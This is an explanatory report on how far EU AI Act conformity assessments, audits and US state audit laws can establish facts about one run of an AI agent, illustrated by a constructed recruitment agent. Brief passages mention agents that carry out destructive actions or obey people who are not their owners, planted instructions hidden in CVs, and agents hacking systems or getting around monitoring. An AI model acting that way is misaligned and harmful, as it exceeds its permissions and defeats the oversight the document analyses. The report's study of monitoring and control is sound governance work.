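# What AI governance frameworks can and cannot establish about the execution paths of AI agents

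## What is an execution path, and what does the law need to know about one?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with external tools, such as databases, email accounts and other companies' web services. Most agents in commercial use rely on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write software and screen job applicants. Agents fall under AI governance frameworks, the laws, technical standards and company procedures that set requirements for AI systems and provide ways of checking them. The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive of these laws, scales its requirements to the risk a system poses.

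Checking relies mainly on four instruments. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements before the system goes on the market or into use. In an audit, an examiner compares a system, or the organisation that runs it, with a set of criteria and reports the result. A periodic review examines a system or its records at set intervals. A log is a record that software writes while the system runs.

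An agent puts together its sequence of actions while it runs, and the sequence may differ the next time. Regulators and courts may still need a yes-or-no answer about one such sequence, such as whether personal data left the company on a certain afternoon or whether an employee could have stopped a payment. How far the four instruments can supply such answers depends first on what happens in a run.

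### How an agent runs

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper on how organisations can control agents, lists the usual parts of an agent. A language model selects the agent's next action. Tools let the agent act on the world outside the model, and memory holds earlier conversations and retrieved documents. Many agents also have guardrails, which are checks the developer has told the agent to apply to its own behaviour.

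Ordinary software connects these parts and runs in a loop. It sends the model a text containing the task, a description of the tools and the results so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an action, such as searching the customer database for a name. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, when a person stops it or when it reaches a limit the developer set.

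The execution path is the sequence of steps, with their inputs and outputs, that an agent takes in one run of this loop. Kaptein and colleagues write it as *P* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ), where each step *s* has a type, an input and an output. They distinguish three types:

- A model call, which they call stochastic because the same input can produce different outputs.
- A tool call, such as a database query, which follows a fixed format and which they call deterministic.
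- A delegation to another agent, which they call composite because the second agent produces a path of its own inside the first.

A person's approval during the run also counts as a step. Whoever builds the system decides how finely to divide the run into steps, and a coarse division can hide a tool call that matters later. The path includes the model's inputs and outputs but not the computation between them. It exists whether or not anyone has recorded it.

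A conventional program also takes different routes for different inputs, but its programmer wrote every branch in advance. For example, it might send invoices over €10,000 to a manager and pay the rest. Someone who reads the code can find each branch, see which condition leads to it and test it. An agent's code contains the loop and the tools but no such branches for the task. Instead, the model's output determines the steps on each run.

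Two runs of the same task can diverge for several reasons. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same input may therefore lead to a database search in one run and an email in another. Small differences spread because each step's output becomes part of the input to later steps. The surroundings can also change, for example when somebody updates a record or a web service fails to respond. An outsider can also plant instructions in text that the agent retrieves, and the model may follow them.

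The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of points at which the model chooses what to do. If it had three reasonable options at each of eight points, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 possible paths. Kaptein and colleagues say they have seen paths from a handful of steps to thousands, though they publish no measurements. They consider the set of possible behaviours potentially unbounded for agents that can write and run their own code.

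### A recruitment agent in eight steps

The following example is constructed, and no real company stands behind it. An employer buys a recruitment agent from a software firm. On a Friday morning a recruiter tells it to screen forty applications for one vacancy and to turn down the unsuitable candidates. The employer has laid down three conditions:

- The head of personnel has authorised the agent to send rejections for this vacancy until noon that day, and can withdraw the authority earlier.
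- The software shows the recruiter each batch of rejections and sends it ten minutes later unless she stops it.
- Health information from the personnel database must not reach the second agent, which ranks the applicants. The first agent may read the database because it also arranges interviews, for which some applicants need adjustments.

One run might look like this.

| Step | Type | Input | Output |
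|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | The recruiter's instruction and the list of tools | Requests for the CVs and for any records on the applicants in the personnel database |
| 2 | Tool call | Request for the CVs | Forty CVs |
| 3 | Tool call | Query to the personnel database | Records on three former employees, one with a note about long sick leave |
| 4 | Model call | The instruction, the CVs and the records | A request to an outside service that checks diplomas, and a summary of each applicant |
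| 5 | Tool call | Names, dates of birth and diplomas, sent to the outside service | Confirmation of thirty-eight diplomas |
| 6 | Delegation | The forty summaries, sent to the second agent | A ranking of the applicants |
| 7 | Model call | The ranking and the outside service's answer | Twenty-six rejection emails, which appear on the recruiter's screen at 11.48 |
| 8 | Tool call | The twenty-six emails | Confirmation from the mail server at 11.58 |

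In another run, the model might check diplomas for only the ten best candidates, skip the personnel database, or ask the recruiter a question before drafting any email.

Every action in the table is of a kind the employer allows. The first agent may read the database and brief the second agent. Whether it broke the third condition depends on what information from the records in step 3 it included in the summaries in step 6. A phrase such as "former employee, often unavailable" could be enough to break it, even if the word "health" never appears. Kaptein and colleagues make the same point with a simpler example. A database read is harmless alone but may be part of a leak if an external email follows, and someone inspecting either step in isolation would not see this.

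### What the AI Act makes of such an agent

The AI Act divides duties between two main roles. The provider develops a system and markets it or puts it into service, and the deployer uses the system under its own authority. Here the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built its own agent would hold both roles. The language model may come from another company, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law then treats the model and the agent as separate objects. The model provider has duties for the general-purpose model, and the agent's provider and deployer have duties for the system that uses it.

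The Act reserves its heaviest requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into this class. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law listed in Annex I of the Act requires third-party assessment. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Nannini and colleagues place agents that screen CVs and rank candidates under point 4(a) of that annex.

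The recruiter's ten minutes at the screen would not take the agent out of the high-risk class. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the draft guidelines require human oversight of high-risk systems, and that a person's involvement does not by itself prevent the classification. Splitting the work between two agents would probably not help either. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as calling for linked systems, including agents, to be assessed as a whole, except for separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work. An agent that ranks applicants hardly fits that exception. The consultation closed in July 2026, but the Commission had not adopted a final text by 20 November, so all this remains provisional.

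The Act has no separate category for agents. In an official FAQ answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model sufficient to cover them. It adds that its regulatory considerations on agents are "only preliminary at this stage". The amending regulation of July 2026 added the words "Agentic AI" to an annex, but only as part of a code that describes which kinds of system an assessment body may examine. On 16 November 2026, members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

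The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI under the product laws in Annex I, partly because the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. If the software firm sells its agent before 2 December 2027, the requirements will apply to that agent only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

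### Four findings of fact

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report on what runtime records can prove, uses four determinations, which cover what an authority would want to know about Friday's recruitment run. A determination is a yes-or-no finding of fact about particular events on an execution path, and a legal consequence depends on it. The middle column below follows Janssen, and the last column applies each question to the run.

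| Determination | What the answer depends on | In the recruitment run |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Whether data of a protected class crossed an external boundary | Whether the details in step 5 were personal data, and whether the diploma service lies outside the boundary |
| Could a human intervene? | Whether a person held authority and had a usable period in which to act | Whether the recruiter had the power to stop the emails, and enough time between 11.48 and 11.58 |
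| Did the information barrier hold? | Whether information derived from a source on one side reached a recipient on the other | Whether anything from the sick-leave note in step 3 reached the second agent in step 6 |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | Whether somebody had granted it, nobody had revoked it, and it covered this act at this moment | Whether the head of personnel's authorisation still stood at 11.58 |

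Given its mandate, a data protection authority would probably ask for the first finding, which it would need to decide whether the employer disclosed applicants' data unlawfully. It would not have to wait until 2027, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to the employer.

The second finding matters most to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and override it. If someone complained about the twenty-six rejections, the question would be whether anyone could have done so that Friday. If the same company developed both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office generally handles this supervision instead of the national authorities.

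Information barriers are most familiar from finance, where a bank has to keep staff who know about a pending takeover apart from staff who trade shares. In Janssen's example, one agent reads confidential deal documents and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A financial supervisor would have to establish whether anything from the documents reached the traders. For the recruitment agent, a national equality body would be more likely to ask this kind of question. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, such bodies can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority where their mandate requires it. But this covers only what was recorded under the Act, which may not include the contents of the forty summaries.

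Courts get involved when the parties disagree about consequences. If the head of personnel withdrew the authorisation at 11.50 and the emails went out at 11.58, the employer and the software firm may each say the other should pay to put things right, and a judge would have to determine whether the authority was still valid when the emails were sent. If a rejected applicant claims damages, any of the other three findings could also become relevant.

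Many properties discussed in AI governance are evaluations of a system or statistics about its behaviour over many cases. Janssen therefore excludes fairness, robustness, non-discrimination, explainability and transparency from the class of determinations. Testers measure such a property by running the system many times and counting the outcomes. The accuracy of a diploma check, for instance, is the share of diplomas it classifies correctly.

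A reliable statistic about many runs may not show what happened in one of them. Suppose the software firm tested its agent in 10,000 runs and found that health information reached the second agent in ten of them, a rate of 0.1%. If the employer then used the agent 2,000 times under similar conditions, it should expect about two leaks. That figure may help the employer decide whether to buy the agent, but it doesn't show whether Friday's run leaked health information. Likewise, proof that Friday's run did leak would show that leaks can happen, but very little about how often.

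Agents also make some of the statistics harder to define. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that the Act's idea of accuracy depends on having a standard for judging outputs correct or incorrect. Their example is an agent that allocates housing assistance and has to balance speed, equity and fraud prevention, a task with no single correct output. Ranking forty applicants poses much the same difficulty. But there is a correct answer to whether the sick-leave note reached the second agent, even if nobody can find it.

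The two kinds of question are harder to separate in court than on paper. When an applicant alleges discrimination in one decision, the court has to evaluate that decision as well as reconstruct it, and it may look at statistics on other applicants to do so. Even Janssen's second determination requires some judgment. The clock shows that the recruiter had ten minutes, but two reasonable inspectors could disagree about whether that is a "usable" period for reading twenty-six emails and the forty summaries behind them.

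## What can a conformity assessment establish before an agent is used?

The software firm has to finish its conformity assessment before any employer uses the recruitment agent, so it cannot examine Friday's run. It can examine how it built the agent, how the agent behaved in tests and what the surrounding software prevents the agent from doing. The firm can use tests to estimate how often something goes wrong, but it can answer a yes-or-no question about a particular run in advance only if built-in limits make one of the answers impossible.

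### What the assessor examines

Article 43 of the AI Act offers two main routes. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own system. Under Annex VII, the system is assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. Nannini and colleagues expect the vast majority of Annex III systems to go through internal control, because only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body. Even a biometric provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a presumption of compliance. Products under Annex I go through the third-party assessment set out in their own product laws. The recruitment agent is not biometric, so the firm will assess it itself.

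In the 2024 text of the Act, internal control has three parts:

- The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, meets Article 17.
- It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.
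- It verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

Legal 500's account of the 2026 amendments mentions no change to these steps, though smaller companies may provide simpler documentation and scale their quality management system to their size.

Much therefore depends on the documentation. Annex IV requires it to describe the system's intended purpose, its architecture, the other systems it interacts with, the oversight measures and any changes the provider has planned. It must also include dated and signed test reports. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, says these duties concern the specific product rather than the company's general risk management, and warns that compiling the file after development is harder. The provider then declares conformity, puts the CE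 mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. No outsider has to read the file before the agent goes on sale, although an authority can ask for it later.

A notified body can inspect the training and test data, demand more tests, run its own if the provider's are inadequate and, as a last resort, obtain access to the model. But it would still be studying documents and tests from before the agent was used. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 no notified body had been formally designated under the Act. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus in the Official Journal of the European Union list the slow start of national assessment frameworks among the reasons for amending the Act.

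Neither procedure covers what the employer decides later. The firm can supply a screen that shows each batch of rejections and a button to stop the batch, but the employer chooses who watches the screen, what else that person has to do at the time, and who may authorise rejections.

The harmonised standards will help less with agents than with simpler systems. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues found that the planned standards did not cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent discovers while running. A provider whose agent has any of these features would have to show directly that the agent meets the Act's requirements, without a presumption of conformity.

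The firm also has to decide how many systems it is assessing. In an example from Nannini and colleagues, an agent that delegates to three specialist agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether the specialists are also on the market separately. Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, as Freshfields reads them, the recruitment agent and the ranking agent would count as one system. Assessing them together would be better, because a leak of health information arises between the two, and separate assessments could find nothing wrong with either.

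The firm cannot rely on the draft yet. Its first part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

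### Why nobody can test every path

A firm can't test every path an agent might take, so testing can't settle everything in advance. Nannini and colleagues show why with a short calculation. An agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can produce up to *k*ⁿ sequences. With ten tools and eight steps, that makes 10⁸, or 100 million. At one test per second, running each sequence once would take a little over three years. An eleventh tool would more than double the number, to 214 million. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot fully describe an agent's behaviour before deployment except in trivial configurations.

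The formula counts sequences of tools, but execution paths also differ in their inputs and outputs. The recruitment agent could call the same tools in the same order twice and mention the sick leave in only one of the runs. Testing each sequence once would therefore leave most paths untested.

However, 100 million exaggerates the variety a tester would encounter. Many sequences make no sense, such as sending rejections before reading any CVs, and a language model would rarely or never produce most of them. A firm might well find that a few hundred sequences account for nearly all runs. The rest would barely affect a statistic about the agent, but they matter a great deal to an applicant whose data leaked during one of them, because she needs a finding about that particular sequence.

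The calculation rules out checking every path individually, but it may still be possible to reach a conclusion about all of them together. For example, nobody has to try every combination of keys to know that an empty cash machine cannot pay out.

### What clean test runs show

In practice the firm will test a sample. Suppose it runs the agent 3,000 times, checks each run for health information reaching the second agent and finds none. If the true breach rate is *p* per run and the runs are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That probability is about 5% at *p* = 0.001 and lower at any higher rate, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the breach rate. For *N* clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/*N*.

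A rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000 breaches in a million runs. An employer that used the agent 2,000 times would have an 86% chance of at least one. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 clean runs cannot rule out 0.1%. To have the same 95% confidence that the employer's chance of any breach was below 5%, the firm would need about 117,000 clean runs.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but test runs often are not. Suppose the firm runs the agent a hundred times on each of thirty vacancies. If a leak depends entirely on the vacancy and its applicants, the repetitions add no information. The firm then has thirty observations instead of 3,000. The upper bound rises to about 9.5%, and it now applies to the share of vacancies that lead to a leak.

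The tester also has to recognise a breach when it occurs. A search for medical terms would miss the phrase "often unavailable". If the check misses half of all breaches, the upper bound on the true rate doubles to 0.2%.

Most importantly, the bound carries over to real use only if real use resembles the tests. An employer may keep different records, write in another language or recruit for jobs the firm never tried. An attack doesn't resemble the tests at all, because an attacker looks for the rare input that works. A breach rate measured on ordinary applications is therefore very weak evidence of how the agent will handle a CV with hidden instructions in it. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, cited by Nannini and colleagues, some deployed agents with email, lasting memory and command-line access carried out destructive actions and complied with requests from people who were not their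 owners.

None of this makes the agent unlawful, because the AI Act does not require an agent to do the same thing every time. Under Article 9, the provider tests the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set beforehand, and acceptable risk may remain. Nannini and colleagues point out that the draft standard on accuracy and robustness likewise specifies metrics and ways of testing rather than fixed outputs. The provider has to demonstrate that the agent's behaviour varies only within the assessed envelope, the range of behaviour that the assessment examined and documented.

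This is a good reason to think conformity assessment is worthwhile despite the 100 million sequences. The firm could set a threshold of one leak in 1,000 runs, explain why it considers that risk acceptable, and meet the threshold with 3,000 independent runs without a leak. One in 1,000 could reasonably be considered too many for health information, and the Act sets no number that would settle this. Nannini and colleagues also consider it an unsolved engineering problem to define the envelope of an agent with many tools and to check that the agent stays inside it.

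But the answer concerns compliance. An agent that stays within this envelope can still leak on Friday.

### Restrictions that hold on every path

The firm can establish more by taking an ability away from the agent. Suppose the agent can reach outside services only through a gateway, a separate program that holds the credentials (passwords or digital keys) and forwards or refuses each request. If the gateway has no credential for any outside service, the agent cannot send data to one, whatever text the model produces and whichever tools it calls, in any order. The firm has to show that the gateway is the only way out and that it refuses such requests. For ten tools, this means inspecting ten sets of permissions instead of 100 million sequences of tool calls.

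Nannini and colleagues consider this kind of restriction essential to the Act's cybersecurity requirement. They would give an agent that summarises emails an interface that can read the inbox but has no function for sending or deleting anything. They do not consider an instruction to the model such as "do not delete files" a security control, because the model may not follow it, especially if an attacker has planted other instructions.

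A restriction can also depend on what has already happened in the run. Nannini and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's permissions according to how far its input can be trusted. The recruitment firm could protect the sick-leave note with a similar rule, under which the gateway blocks any further message to the second agent once the first agent has opened the personnel database. The first agent would then have to obtain the ranking before consulting the database to arrange interviews. Provided the second agent cannot read the database itself and neither agent keeps any memory between runs, nothing from the database could influence the ranking on any path, and the firm could establish this before selling any copies.

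Such rules make the agent less useful. An agent with no outside channel could not check diplomas or reject applicants by email. The gateway could limit the mail tool to a fixed rejection text and to addresses taken from the applications, which would leave little room for a leak. But the diploma service needs names and dates of birth to do its check. The firm can control where it sends the data and which fields it includes, but it can't promise that no personal data will leave.

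For the four determinations in the recruitment example, the division looks roughly like this.

| Determination | What a restriction can guarantee for every run | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Nothing leaves, if the agent has no outside channel | What the agent sent, if its task requires an outside channel |
| Could a human intervene? | The mail gateway holds each batch for ten minutes and cancels it if somebody presses stop | Whether the recruiter was at her screen, had the power to stop the batch and could judge it in that time |
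| Did the information barrier hold? | The first agent cannot contact the second after opening the database | Whether a summary drew on the database, if the agent may still brief the second agent afterwards |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | The gateway sends nothing unless a register shows a current authorisation | Whether the register matched what the head of personnel had decided by 11.58 |

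A restriction can show that a leak was impossible, but its absence does not mean that a leak occurred. A restriction also covers only the channels the firm has identified, and the firm may overlook a shared folder or a monitoring service that stores copies of the agent's messages at another company. The restriction may also fail if the employer changes the settings after installation or the gateway has a fault.

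Restrictions also do not prevent harm the agent can do with the permissions it keeps. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey in which Kim and colleagues found that existing defences against attacks on agents did not prevent harmful actions within an agent's legitimate permissions or stop an attack on one tool from spreading to others. Limiting permissions is manageable for an agent with three tools, but Nannini and colleagues know of no ready-made product that does it for a platform on which customers can connect hundreds of their own tools.

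### Tools the agent finds for itself

Listing an agent's channels requires knowing its tools in advance. Some agents look for tools while they run, for example in an online directory of services. The recruitment agent might receive a foreign diploma that its usual service cannot check, find a registry in the applicant's country and send the applicant's name and date of birth there. No test would have covered that registry, and the firm may not know it exists.

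Article 25(4) of the AI Act assumes that the provider of a high-risk system knows its suppliers in advance. It requires the provider and the suppliers of its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The 2024 text exempts suppliers who make their tools public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Nannini and colleagues object that a provider cannot have signed such an agreement with a supplier the agent finds during a run. They also see no way under the Act to make that supplier cooperate with the provider's post-market monitoring, since a recital only encourages it. If an agent finds its own tools, the assessed list of tools can therefore be out of date on the first day of use.

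Legal 500 reports that, under the 2026 amendments, a breach of the revised Article 25, including its rule on written agreements, can now cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The article will apply to the recruitment agent from December 2027, together with the other high-risk obligations. On a literal reading, the provider could then be in breach if the agent used a single unknown registry. A court might apply the rule only to tools the provider chose to build in, but a cautious firm would be unlikely to rely on that.

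A fine does not give the firm a contract with an unknown service, so the firm's practical option is to have the gateway forward requests only to a fixed list of services with which the firm has agreements. If the agent finds the foreign registry, the gateway blocks the request and the recruiter checks the diploma herself. The provider gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but its assessment covers every tool the agent can reach.

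### When the agent changes after the assessment

An assessment describes the system the firm assessed, but agents can change in use. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. If the employer makes a substantial modification, the employer takes on the provider's duties.

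Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change. The easiest to classify is adaptation the provider anticipated, such as choosing tools from a documented list or using documents retrieved during the run. This is not a substantial modification if the provider also tested and documented it and assessed its risks. In continued learning, the system itself changes, for example when the provider retrains the model on recruiters' decisions. If the initial assessment did not cover such learning, the result may be a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation.

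The hardest case is what they call emergent behavioural drift. An agent may start combining tools in ways nobody anticipated, or accumulate memories that gradually change its behaviour. The recruitment agent might store a note after each vacancy about which candidates the recruiter preferred. After a year, it could rank applicants quite differently, although nobody has changed its code or model.

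These examples of drift don't all fit the legal definition equally well. Stored notes are part of the system, so their growth is at least a change to it. A strange combination of tools may instead be a rare path that the agent could have taken from the start but that the tests missed. In that case, the agent has not changed and the assessment was at fault.

Older product law offers a test for software changes. The Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules, treats a product as substantially modified by software when three conditions hold, as Nannini and colleagues summarise it:

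1. The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has risen.
3. Somebody makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

The test works for ordinary updates. Suppose the software firm released a version that also predicted how long each applicant would stay in the job. This would change the agent's function, and the version would count as a new product once the firm supplied it to employers if the original risk assessment had not anticipated the change and the risk to applicants rose. The test works badly for the agent with a year of notes, because that agent changed without a new release and nobody can name the day it changed. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

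The AI Act partly resolves this difficulty, because Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification even if the same deployer keeps using the system and there is no new release. It remains unclear when a gradual change becomes such a modification, and how specifically a provider must foresee a change for it not to be treated as one. If a sentence in the documentation such as "the agent may develop new ways of working" were enough, hardly any drift would count. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidance on substantial modification, but Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that the Commission had set no date for it and that agents were not on the agenda.

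Even a clear legal threshold would be hard to apply, because drift is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the firm's tests found one breach in 1,000 runs, and an employer then counts five in its first 2,000 runs instead of the expected two. The agent may have become worse, but even if its breach rate had not changed, about one employer in nineteen would see five or more breaches by chance.

To tell the difference, the firm needs to know the agent's state at each point. Nannini and colleagues recommend that the provider regularly save the list of tools, the memory and the rules in force, monitor measures of behaviour against the original assessment, set thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and record how it decides whether a change is a substantial modification. They cite experiments by Rath suggesting that drift in groups of cooperating agents is measurable, though it does not progress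 steadily. They also say there are hardly any validated methods for evaluating such groups.

They conclude from this that providers cannot place a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market. They argue that a provider cannot meet the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale if it cannot tell when its agent has moved outside what was assessed. This is convincing for accuracy, because an employer can learn little about its current agent from a figure measured before a year of unrecorded changes.

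The conclusion does not hold for restrictions that apply on every path. An agent with no outside channel does not gain one through drift, however strange its rankings become. Elsewhere the paper is more lenient, saying that a provider need not have solved these engineering problems before sale, but must have identified them, documented how it reduces them and be able to detect when its measures fall short. A provider can also avoid much of the drift by keeping the same model version, erasing the memory after each run and allowing only a fixed list of tools. If the agent needs memory, the provider can keep copies of it. When an agent's drift can't be traced, its provider has usually chosen not to take these steps, although a firm that rents its model from another company may not be able to keep an old version for long.

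Nannini and colleagues are also wrong to describe their conclusion as "the current legal position". When they wrote in April 2026, the high-risk requirements were not due to apply until August. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed them, so until December 2027 they do not prohibit selling a recruitment agent with untraceable drift, though the GDPR and other laws still apply.

Some of these agents may escape the requirements for longer, because those sold to private employers before that date must meet them only after a significant change in design. Legal 500 explains that authorities are to judge such changes by type and model, and a recital of the 2024 Act equates them with substantial modifications. Whether drift counts as a modification could decide whether an agent sold to a private employer in November 2027 ever has to meet the requirements. A firm that cannot trace the drift would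 be unable to tell whether they apply.

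## What can audits and periodic reviews establish afterwards?

An auditor who arrives a month after Friday's recruitment run may find records of it, which did not exist at the time of the conformity assessment. Many audits never look at such records, however. An audit can examine how an organisation manages its AI systems, whether a developer keeps its published safety commitments, or what an agent did in a selection of its runs. Only the last kind covers execution paths, and it can settle questions only about the runs it selects.

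### Auditing the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. To be certified, the software firm would have to show that it has an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, audits itself at planned intervals and corrects the faults it finds. An outside certification body checks this, usually with a full audit every three years and a smaller one each year in between.

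The auditor reads procedures, interviews staff and asks for examples of the procedures in use. For the recruitment agent, the auditor might read its risk assessment and follow one customer complaint through to the correction. A clean result is evidence that the firm's routines worked at the time of the audit. This matters to an employer choosing a supplier, because a firm that investigates complaints is more likely to discover a leak than one that ignores them. But even if the firm followed every procedure, its agent could still have passed on the sick-leave note that Friday. A bad result would be just as inconclusive about the agent's behaviour, since a firm with no AI policy may sell an agent that has never leaked anything.

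Janssen objects more narrowly that ISO/IEC 42001 does not define what a record must contain for anyone to recover a legal finding from it. An auditor could therefore confirm that the firm keeps exactly the logs its procedures require, even if nobody could tell from those logs whether the information barrier held.

The certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act either, because the quality management system that the Act requires has a separate European standard, which Nannini and colleagues list as the draft prEN 18286.

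The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a voluntary guide to the same kind of work. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify anyone against it. An auditor can compare a company with the framework, but the result would again describe the company's processes. Janssen points out that the framework does not specify what a record of a run should contain.

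### Auditing a developer's safety commitments

New American rules on AI audits focus much more on the companies that develop the most capable models than on the employers that use agents. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, goes furthest. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with similar laws in California and New York and finds that only Illinois requires an independent audit.

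The duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028 each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year.

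Section 10(d) of the Illinois law requires the auditor's report to describe whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10, which contains the framework and transparency rules, and to explain any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for this, although the developer can restrict copying and note-taking.

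This list does not include a review of individual runs, but the auditor might still ask for records of some. If a developer had promised to monitor its agents for attempts to get around its controls, records of a few dozen runs would help show whether it kept that promise. The auditor would use those runs as evidence about the monitoring and would not have to report what happened in any one of them.

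The Illinois law deals with particular events in Section 15, which requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. The report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A leaked sick-leave note would be far too small to qualify. The Act confines the annual audit to Section 10, although Skadden describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. The auditor will therefore examine how the developer's framework deals with incidents, but does not have to check whether a particular incident report was accurate.

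California's governor approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text of one. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The auditor's report must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access to systems. This could be useful for agents. If an auditor had to assess an information barrier and could not tell from the company's records whether it had held, the auditor would have to disclose that.

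The other law creates a class of state-designated assessors called independent verification organizations. Its sponsor, Sen. McNerney, calls it the first state framework of its kind (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write the criteria for designation by January 2028 and consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system "in operation". That makes the law more relevant to deployed agents, but it does not require any company to undergo an audit. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the designated standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This seems right, because a clean audit is better evidence of the defendant's care than of what happened in the run that did the harm.

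On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an external auditor each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee receives their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

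The accord comes closest to addressing execution paths, because an agent breaks into a system during a run, and monitoring can catch the break-in only by examining runs. But the external auditor assesses the monitoring. Monitoring that catches 99 of 100 break-ins might well pass, and the audit would not identify the one that was missed.

| Instrument | Who must undergo an audit | What the auditor examines | Must the auditor examine individual runs? |
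|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency; internal controls | No |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody under this law, which regulates auditors from 2029 | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | No |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of an AI system or model | No |
| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | No |

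Even if the employer were in Chicago or Los Angeles, none of these texts would have required anyone to look at Friday's run.

### Reviewing a sample of runs

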